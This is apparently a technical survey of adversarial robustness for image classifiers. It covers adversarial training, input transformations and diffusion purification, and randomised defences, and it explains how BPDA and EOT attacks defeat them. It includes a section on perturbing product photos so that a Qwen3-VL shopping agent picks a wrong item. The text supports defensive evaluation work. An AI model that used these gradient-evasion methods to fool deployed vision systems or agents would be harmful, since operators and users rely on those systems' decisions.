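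Combining two networks can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of an ordinary and a robust classifier, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. The most robust single network there has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The ensemble's clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than 1 point lower, but every input has to go through both networks.

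### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with changes of up to 2 pixel steps. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 31.49% at that limit, 13.21% at 4 pixel steps and 8.15% at 5.

Adversarial training can make a model more robust under one measure of distance but less robust under others. In the linear example from the earlier sections, training removed the fifty weak inputs and left a single input with a weight of 2. An attacker who changes every input equally could reverse the original model's answer with changes of 0.075, but needs changes four times as large, 0.3, after training. For an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, the necessary change fell from 0.37 to 0.30, and for one who may alter only a single input, it fell from 0.45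 to 0.30. All three shifts occur because the trained model relies on only one input.

Real networks usually keep some protection when the distance measure changes, but it can be much weaker than a single score suggests. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with three distance measures and reports worst-case failures that the $\ell_\infty$ score did not reveal. Architecture also matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that using a small stack of convolutions instead of the layer that first cuts an image into patches improved $\ell_\infty$ robustness, and improved robustness to unseen $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks even more.

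Robustness to attacks also differs from robustness to image corruptions such as fog and blur. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones had 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unusually bad case, though. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, the ordinary model has 73.46% accuracy, while the three models on the list that were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks have 76.78%, 80.12% and 82.82%. The best model for such corruptions has 92.78%, so training directly for fog and blur is the better choice for someone worried about them.

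### Attacks that transfer to other models

A robust model can also make other people's models easier to attack. An attacker who cannot see a target's weights can make adversarial samples on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that they work on the target too. Awad and colleagues trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For the main test, they attacked four small surrogates of each kind and tried the results on eight larger targets of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet images. The targets had the following average accuracies:

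| Surrogate used to make the attack | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks made using robust surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target, by 6 points for ordinary targets and 35 points for robust ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on shared features, such as an animal's head and legs, whereas ordinary models rely more on textures that vary from model to model. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced the models' answers, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

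The attacks used a budget of 16 pixel steps, eight times the budget in training, so the 13.16% does not show that robust models fail within the limit they were trained for. A white-box attacker gains nothing from transfer, because they can use the target's own gradients. Transfer is a risk for defenders who keep their weights secret while others publish robust models trained for the same task.

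## Transforming the input before the model sees it

Adversarial training is no use to someone who cannot retrain the model. A company may rent its classifier from another firm, or run many products on one large network and find that retraining it would disrupt them. Input transformation only requires applying an operation $g$ to the input before the model receives it. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues say in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* that this appeals to businesses because they can add it to an existing machine-learning service without large changes. The simplest operations also need very little computation.

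Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that transforming inputs also distorts clean samples, and that developers have to design a different transformation for each type of data.

### Building the transformation

An adversarial perturbation is usually faint, while the object is large and obvious, so discarding fine detail might remove the perturbation and leave the object. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of doing this on ImageNet.

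Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept three bits per value, which leaves eight levels instead of the usual 256.

JPEG compression cuts the image into small blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding finer patterns more coarsely. Guo and colleagues used quality level 75 out of 100.

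Total variation minimisation drops each pixel with probability one half, then builds a smooth image that roughly agrees with the pixels that remain. If the mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others, it solves

$$\min_z\;\lVert m\odot(z-x)\rVert_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.03.

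Image quilting rebuilds the input image from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches taken from clean training images. For each position on a grid, it finds the patches closest to the input, pastes one of them in and chooses seams that hide the joins. All the pixels in the result come from clean images, so the attacker can only influence which patches the method uses.

A more ambitious approach is to purify the input with a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend, a 2018 defence for CIFAR-10, uses a network that estimates how probable an image is. PixelDefend moves the input towards the most probable image within a fixed distance, on the theory that adversarial samples are improbable. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

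### Attackers who do not know about the transformation

Guo and colleagues report that their best defences stopped 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks, with perturbations that changed pixel values by 8% on average. Their grey-box attacker had the model's architecture and weights but did not know about the transformation. Their black-box attacker also had the wrong weights, because the attack ran against an ordinary ResNet-50 while the deployed network had trained on transformed images. All the attacks were untargeted.

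The 90% figure therefore depended on retraining, which users of these defences hope to avoid. When Guo and colleagues put total variation minimisation or quilting in front of an ordinary network, it classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly. Without a transformation, the same network classified 76% of clean images correctly.

They also compared their retrained networks with a network from Tramèr's group that had undergone ensemble adversarial training:

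| Attack | Total variation minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.29% | 69.66% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 31.37% | 39.55% | 69.15% |
| Iterative FGSM | 40.99% | 33.22% | 5.07% |
| DeepFool | 44.69% | 34.54% | 1.84% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.41% | 30.51% | 22.23% |

DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. The adversarially trained network did better against FGSM, which had supplied its training samples, than against the other attacks. Guo and colleagues concluded that transformations generalise better because they don't rely on assumptions about the attack, whereas adversarial training prepares a model for one particular attack. They added that an adversarially trained network is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradient attacks on it directly. Quilting and total variation minimisation are hard to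 differentiate and involve random choices.

This comparison was unfair to adversarial training because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not know about the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the transformations. Ensemble adversarial training is also a one-step method, so its failure against iterative attacks is not evidence against PGD training.

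The table also shows a warning sign in that iterative FGSM, which searches more thoroughly than plain FGSM, did less damage against total variation minimisation. The attack was optimising against the network without the transformation, so the extra steps probably fitted the perturbation to details that the transformation then removed.

### Getting past the transformation with BPDA

A white-box attacker wants the gradient of the whole system, $L(\theta,g(x),t)$, for a target class $t$. By the chain rule it is

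$$\nabla_x L(\theta,g(x),t)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(\theta,z,t)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The last factor is the model's gradient at the transformed input, which the attacker can compute as usual. The matrix $J_g(x)$ describes how each output of the transformation responds to a small change in each input. For rounding, this matrix is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the product gives the attacker no useful gradient.

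Backward pass differentiable approximation replaces only this matrix. A transformation that keeps the image recognisable satisfies $g(x)\approx x$, and the function that returns $x$ unchanged has the identity matrix as its $J$. Substituting the identity gives

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,g(x),t)\approx\nabla_z L(\theta,z,t)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker therefore transforms the current image, computes the model's gradient there and applies it to the untransformed image. In a targeted PGD attack, each step becomes

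$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_z L(\theta,z,t)\big|_{z=g(x^{k})}\Big).$$

If $g$ is not close to the identity, the attacker can compute gradients using any smooth function that approximates it. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds it exceeds. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold with a ramp when computing gradients. With a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the attack that the defence's developers used.

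The attack still uses the real transformation in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors tend to average out.

To break bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, Athalye and colleagues treated each transformation as the identity function when computing gradients. For total variation minimisation and quilting, they also averaged gradients over the random choices. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class, and used the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, a normalised Euclidean change of 0.01. The strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy at that size.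 Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 0% and the model assigned every image to its target class.

The developers told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process, but it would then no longer be a defence against a white-box attacker.

PixelDefend also failed. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and dismissed attacks on the full system as requiring too much computation and likely to suffer from vanishing gradients. BPDA avoids differentiating through the purifier, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

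### Rounding in the linear example

The linear model from the earlier sections has a weight of 2 on one strong input and 0.2 on each of fifty weak ones. Suppose a defender rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before the model computes its score.

| | Clean value | Clean, rounded | Attacked value | Attacked, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fifty weak inputs (each) | 0.03 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
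| Score | **0.9** | **0.6** | **−0.3** | **−0.6** |

On the clean sample, a tiny change to any input leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD started from the clean sample therefore change nothing, and the score stays at 0.6. A defender who ran only these attacks would conclude that the defence works perfectly.

BPDA treats the rounding as the identity, so its gradient is the list of weights, and it subtracts 0.1 from every input. The weak inputs fall to −0.07 and the defence rounds them to −0.1, which brings the score to −0.6. This is worse for the defender than the −0.3 the attacker could reach without the defence. With PGD steps of 0.025, the score is still 0.6 after the first step and 0.4 after the third, then drops to −0.6 at the fourth. BPDA continues even when a step leaves the score unchanged, because its gradient does not depend on whether the score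 has moved.

Rounding helps slightly at smaller budgets. The attacker must shift each input by just over 0.08 to turn the score negative, compared with 0.075 without rounding. But at a budget of 0.1, an attacker who didn't know about the rounding would succeed too, because FGSM on the bare model also subtracts 0.1 from every input.

### Why the weakness remains

If $g$ barely changes an image, the unchanged model receives almost exactly the input that the attacker designed.

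Rounding can erase individual small changes without reducing the average change. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 pixel steps apart, so a shift of 8 usually disappears. But if colour values are evenly spread, the shift pushes about 22% of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 36 instead of 8. The average shift is still 8, so a model that adds up many small changes will respond much as it would without rounding.

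A purifier can change the image much more than rounding does, as long as the result looks natural. This works only if no natural-looking images are adversarial. Athalye and colleagues tested this with Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They found that the generator could produce digits that were close to clean samples but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect purifier would return these digits unchanged, but the actual one altered them, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

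### Diffusion purification

DiffPure first mixes noise into the input:

$$x_\tau=\sqrt{a_\tau}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_\tau}\,n.$$

Here $n$ is Gaussian noise and $a_\tau$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $\tau$ increases. The diffusion model then gradually removes the noise to produce a new image for the classifier. DiffPure uses 100 noise steps on CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model trained on up to 1,000. With the usual settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 pixel levels, five times an attack budget of 8, so it largely hides the perturbation. More noise would hide it better but also destroy more of the picture.

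DiffPure's developers reported that it did much better than earlier defences, including adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's original robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%. The developers noted that purification was too slow for real-time use and did not help against changes in colour.

DiffPure is hard to test because the exact gradient runs through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Many researchers used BPDA with the identity instead. This works against JPEG and blurring, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images, so the identity is a poor approximation.

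A better stand-in for the purifier is hard to find. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried taking gradients from a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, but the resulting attack did no more damage to a diffusion purifier than random noise. PGD through the purifier itself reduced accuracy from about 71% to an average of 19.9%, but took two days on two high-end processors.

DiffPure's developers had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead used a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which fits in memory and let them compute its gradient directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38%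 with the adjoint method to 46.84% with the new gradients. Under AutoAttack with the new gradients, it was still 63.60%, so this standard test for adversarially trained models was too weak here.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed the gradient of the full purifier by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. They used 200 PGD steps and averaged over 20 noise draws at each step, which left DiffPure with 45.83% accuracy. Doubling the number of steps or draws did not lower the accuracy further. This figure is close to Lee and Kim's, which suggests that it is about right for an attacker who gets one try.

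### More errors in the gradients

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found mistakes in earlier code for computing these gradients. Rounding errors made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and some attacks averaged over too few noise draws.

The most serious mistake was leaving out the gradients of the guidance when attacking purifiers that use the input to guide denoising. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so without those gradients the attack has no gradient with respect to the input. Kassis and colleagues included them and reduced MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy from a claimed 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the defender purified each input 128 times and took a majority vote.

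*CLIPure* (2025) describes a similar mistake in its own evaluation. CLIPure purifies the internal representation of an image instead of its pixels, and a break in the gradient computation had hidden how vulnerable the method was.

These are the main corrections on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a guided variant of DiffPure, and DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Corrected figure | Source of the correction |
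|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 71.29% | 45.83% | Li and colleagues |
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 48.05% | Kassis and colleagues |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | Lee and Kim |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% | Lee and Kim |
| MimicDiffusion (majority vote) | 92.67% | 25.78% | Kassis and colleagues |

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a new kind of network and still compares it with the old figure of 71.29% for DiffPure. Others had shown years earlier that the DiffPure figure was far too high.

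### Repeated attempts

DiffPure adds different noise each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a single purification understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same input. If an altered image has a 90% chance of being classified correctly on each try, the chance that it is classified correctly on all ten independent tries is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

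When Kassis and colleagues counted a sample as lost if any of ten purifications led to a wrong answer, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 17.19%. With a majority vote over the ten, it was 39.45%. The lower figure applies to a spam filter that lets people retry freely, while the single-try figures better fit a system that blocks a sender after one failure. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure in front of a WideResNet had 12.11% accuracy when one wrong answer across eight purifications counted as a loss, and 29.69% with a majority vote.

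Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification fails in principle. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attack with correct gradients can steer it into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. Supporters of purification had assumed that the denoiser returns a natural image whatever the attacker does.

Their last attack spreads smooth changes over many neighbouring pixels. It limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so the results are not comparable with those above. Under this attack, DiffPure with a majority vote had about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 0.78%. Neither approach protected against the attack, which weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that input-side defences generalise better. However, Li and colleagues found that their purifier was much more robust than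 adversarial training to several kinds of change that neither defence had been trained on.

The ADBM purifier is a diffusion model fine-tuned to turn noisy adversarial samples back into clean ones. It was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The classifier stays the same, but the defender now has to train a purifier on adversarial samples, which brings back some of the extra computation of adversarial training.

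Purification has become much faster, though. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure with a single denoising step, using a sampler that adds no further noise, had 91.80% clean and 41.41% robust accuracy, compared with 90.49% and 45.83% for the usual 100 steps.

### Dithering for frozen models

Interest in transformations that need little computation has revived because many systems now rely on large vision models that their users cannot easily retrain. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, protect such models with Floyd-Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to unprocessed neighbouring pixels. This roughly preserves average colours, and the picture remains recognisable with very few levels. A blur then smooths out the resulting speckle.

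Dithering images to three levels and blurring them gave DINOv2, a frozen vision model, 90.83% clean accuracy on an image classification task, compared with 94.89% without the defence. The strongest attack tested, with a budget of 3/255, optimises a perturbation to survive random resizing, rotation and similar changes. Under this attack, accuracy was 0.39% with no defence, 2.75% with JPEG compression and 79.55% with dithering and blurring. A diffusion purifier had similar accuracy under attack, at 79.42%, but its clean accuracy was only 80.60%.

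That attacker did not know about the dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about it and replaced the gradient of the rounding with the identity, as in BPDA. Accuracy fell only to 77.33%, and they concluded that the defence is robust even to an adaptive attack.

This conclusion is premature. As they describe it, the informed attack imitates the rounding but leaves out the blur, even though a blur is smooth and an attacker can compute its exact gradient. Their tests of a blur without dithering, where accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, have the same gap. The attack also malfunctioned when it rounded the image at every step, and even the undefended model then kept 91.61% accuracy. An attack that includes the full defence might do much better, so 77.33% is best read as an upper bound.

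### Purifying what a shopping agent sees

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attacker against an AI agent that chooses products from a web page. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that processes images and text. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent picks it, which makes this a targeted attack. The budget is 64/255, so people can notice the change but still recognise the product.

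| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, four steps, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost most of its remaining protection once the attacker used BPDA. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier result in the same direction. JPEG cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through JPEG raised it to 53.3%.

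The purifiers held up much better, but the attack on them was fairly weak. It took 60 steps and averaged over two noise draws at each, whereas Li and colleagues needed 200 steps and 20 draws to get a reliable figure for DiffPure, so Lin and colleagues treat the figures in the last column as upper bounds. Lin and colleagues also tested only 60 pages, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of more than 12 points either way.

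The four-step version took about one second to purify a page once, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200-step method. The purifier also has to work at the page's full resolution. Most diffusion purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, and on questions about text in photographs this alone increased the loss of clean accuracy from 4.0 to 35.7 points.

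## Randomising the input

When the system transforms its input at random, an attacker cannot find out in advance which transformation it will apply and adjust the attack to it, as they could with a fixed one. Diffusion purification relies partly on this unpredictability, but simpler kinds of randomisation need no generative model and take almost no computation.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ImageNet classifiers. The input image is 299 pixels on each side. The defence picks a whole number from 299 to 330 and resizes the image to that many pixels on each side, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest of the frame with zeros. An image resized to $r$ pixels fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns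 is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=12{,}528.$$

The classifier needs no retraining. Inception v3 classified 97.3% of 5,000 clean images correctly with the random steps added, having classified all 5,000 correctly without them.

Xie and colleagues argued that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network, so a small change in the image's scale or position should make the perturbation less effective. An attacker who knows that the input will be randomised still doesn't know which change will be applied. In one test, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 2.6% on 330-pixel images, and enlarging the attacked images by one pixel raised it to 97.8%.

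They accepted that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but said such an attack was computationally impossible and might not even converge. Their own strongest attack used 21 fixed patterns and tried to fool the classifier on all of them. Under this attack, the lowest accuracy for Inception v3 on freshly drawn patterns was 32.8%, using FGSM with a budget of 10 pixel steps. For a ResNet with 101 layers, it was 21.7%.

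The same one-step attack on the undefended Inception v3 had left 33.0% accuracy, so at this budget the defence gave no benefit against an attacker who planned for it. The Carlini-Wagner attack was much less effective on fresh patterns, leaving 62.9% accuracy, compared with 0.6% on the 21 patterns it had trained against. Its perturbations had overfitted to those 21 patterns, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who uses more.

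### Expectation over transformation

An attacker does not need to know the draw if one perturbation works for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for such a perturbation. Write $h$ for the random operation, since $t$ stands for the target class, and $T$ for the distribution it comes from. The attacker wants the loss for the target class to be low on average:

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim T}\big[L(\theta,h(x'),t)\big].$$

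With finitely many patterns, this average is a weighted sum with one term for each pattern. The weights don't depend on the image, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates it from $m$ draws, using the chain rule for each:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb E_{h\sim T}\big[L(\theta,h(x'),t)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}J_{h_j}(x')^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(\theta,z,t)\Big|_{z=h_j(x')}.$$

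Resizing and padding are linear, so the attacker can compute each matrix $J_{h_j}$ exactly. For a discontinuous operation, the attacker also uses BPDA. The random error in the gradient estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so using four times as many draws halves it. PGD steps against the sign of this estimate and makes $m$ new draws before the next step. The new draws prevent the perturbation from being tailored to a fixed set of patterns, as it was in the 21-pattern attack.

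Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random resizing and padding, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 100% of the images. They got this result even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten of ten random draws. They didn't need to go through all 12,528 patterns, because the patterns are so alike that a perturbation that fools a good sample of them fools the rest.

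### Dropping inputs at random in the linear example

The linear model from the earlier sections has a weight of 2 on one strong input of 0.3 and a weight of 0.2 on each of fifty weak inputs of 0.03. Suppose the defence doubles each weak input with probability one half, otherwise sets it to zero, and always leaves the strong input unchanged. The doubling makes up for the dropped inputs, so the average clean score stays at 0.9.

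An attacker who computes the gradient from one draw sees only the weak inputs that this draw kept, typically 25 of them. The others have a gradient of zero, so FGSM leaves them alone. On the draw that the attacker used, the score falls to −0.3 and the attack seems to have worked. On a new draw, about half of the shifted inputs drop out and some untouched ones come in:

| Average contribution on a new draw | Attack from one draw | Attack averaged over ten draws |
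|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shifted weak inputs | −0.35 (25 inputs) | −0.7 (nearly all 50) |
| Untouched weak inputs | 0.15 (25 inputs) | About 0 |
| Score | **0.2** | **−0.3** |

The one-draw attack therefore leaves the answer correct on average. With ten draws, a given weak input has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being missing from all of them, so the averaged gradient covers almost every input.

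The score still varies with each random draw. A weak input at −0.07 subtracts 0.028 if the defence keeps it and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.014. For fifty independent inputs, the standard deviation of the sum is about 0.1. The average score of −0.3 is therefore about three standard deviations below zero, and the model classifies the attacked sample correctly in about one of every 770 draws.

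In a linear model, the average score over random draws equals the score without the defence. This kind of randomness can therefore make the outcome less certain, but it can't reduce the average damage.

Stochastic activation pruning works similarly inside a network, dropping neurons at random and scaling up the ones it keeps. Its developers tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack and reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

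### Attacks that make one draw per step

An attacker can also get the benefit of averaging without computing averages. Suppose PGD attacks the linear example in steps of 0.025, with one draw per step. A weak input moves whenever the draw keeps it, and reaches the limit after four moves. After 20 steps, each weak input has a 99.9% chance of being at the limit.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found the same with real defences. They reran untargeted attacks that had broken five randomised defences, this time without EOT, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Against random resizing and padding, the attack with EOT had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients. PGD without EOT succeeded on 100% of the images with 200 gradients. Against the strongest of Guo's input transformations, it succeeded on 99.0%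 with 1,000 gradients, and its lowest success rate across the five defences was 96.1%.

Targeted attacks gave a similar result on a simpler defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees either way. An attacker limited to 50 gradients hit the target 99.0% of the time, whether they took 50 steps with one random rotation per step or 10 steps with five per step. Most randomised defences fail even against attacks designed for fixed models, which their developers had assumed randomness would defeat.

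EOT becomes useful when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255. With 1,000 gradients, the attack hit its target 40.3% of the time using ten draws per step and 34.8% using one. Noise this heavy obstructs targeted attacks, at least ones of this length, but it also makes ordinary images much harder to classify.

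### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender can combine many random operations if one is too weak. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) did this in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defence, BaRT, uses a collection of 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling and colour shifts. Attackers can reliably defeat each of these when it is used alone. For each image, BaRT selects up to ten and applies them in random order with random settings.

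NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives these ImageNet results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with five transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with ten transformations | 65% | 36% |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |

Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. Raff and colleagues claimed a 24-fold improvement on earlier work, which is 36% divided by 1.5%. But 1.5% is the figure for Kurakin's network, which had trained only on one-step attacks, so the 24-fold figure does not measure improvement over PGD training.

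The attack on BaRT was also weaker than it looked. It combined EOT with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared ways of computing the gradient. All the attacks took 40 steps with a budget of 16/255.

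| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy, nearly full BaRT | Accuracy, only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitations worked less well in the attack than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. This was partly because each output pixel of an imitation depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the imitation could not copy an operation such as cropping, which moves pixels much further. The imitations had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered.

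Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used transformations with exact gradients, to rule out errors from approximating them, and searched automatically for the most robust settings. The defence kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette under ordinary EOT. AutoAttack with EOT was less effective, leaving 85.46%, partly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is random.

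The paper's new attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%. EOT computes the loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The new attack instead averages the raw class scores over the draws, then maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines several running averages of past gradients to choose each step. Each change either reduces noise in the gradient estimates or helps the attack cope with it. The attack reduced accuracy only to 23% when it used the running averages alone, and to 51% when it used all the other changes without them.

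The following table compares the tuned defence with adversarial training, at budgets of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
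| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

On Imagenette, random transformations were about a sixth as robust as adversarial training, but they would have appeared almost twice as robust in a test with ordinary EOT.

Combining random transformations with adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 but still did worse than adversarial training alone. It is hard to find a training attack that is strong enough. Ten PGD steps are nearly as effective as the best known attack on an ordinary network, but the new attack on random transformations needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough compute for only 50 steps in training.

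The BaRT paper reported that with ten transformations, successive attack steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, and took this as evidence that no single perturbation could remain effective under so many combinations. Later results favour a different explanation, that the gradient estimates were too noisy for the attack to make progress.

BaRT's reported resistance to targeted attacks also looks doubtful. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on transformed images, then attacked versions with up to six transformations. Both targeted and untargeted attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Nobody in these studies repeated the targeted test with all ten transformations.

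*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) rates BaRT more favourably, calling it one of the few defences to remain robust against attacks tailored to it and citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is well above random resizing's 0%, but about 15 points below plain adversarial training in Sitawarin's comparison.

### When randomness can help

Suppose a system applies one of two operations to each input, and no perturbation within the budget fools the model after both. If the system always applies the same operation, the attacker can prepare for it and succeed every time. If it picks one at random with equal probability, the attacker succeeds at most half the time. But randomising doesn't help if a single perturbation works against both operations. Random resizing fails because such perturbations exist for practically every image.

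Training tends to weaken randomisation further as a defence. Heavily transformed images are hard to classify, so developers usually fine-tune the model on them until it learns to ignore the transformations. But a model that gives the same answer whichever transformation is chosen is no harder to attack than one with no random step.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier labels each input by its sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1, which pushes many inputs of the negative class above 0, so the classifier mislabels them. Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness.

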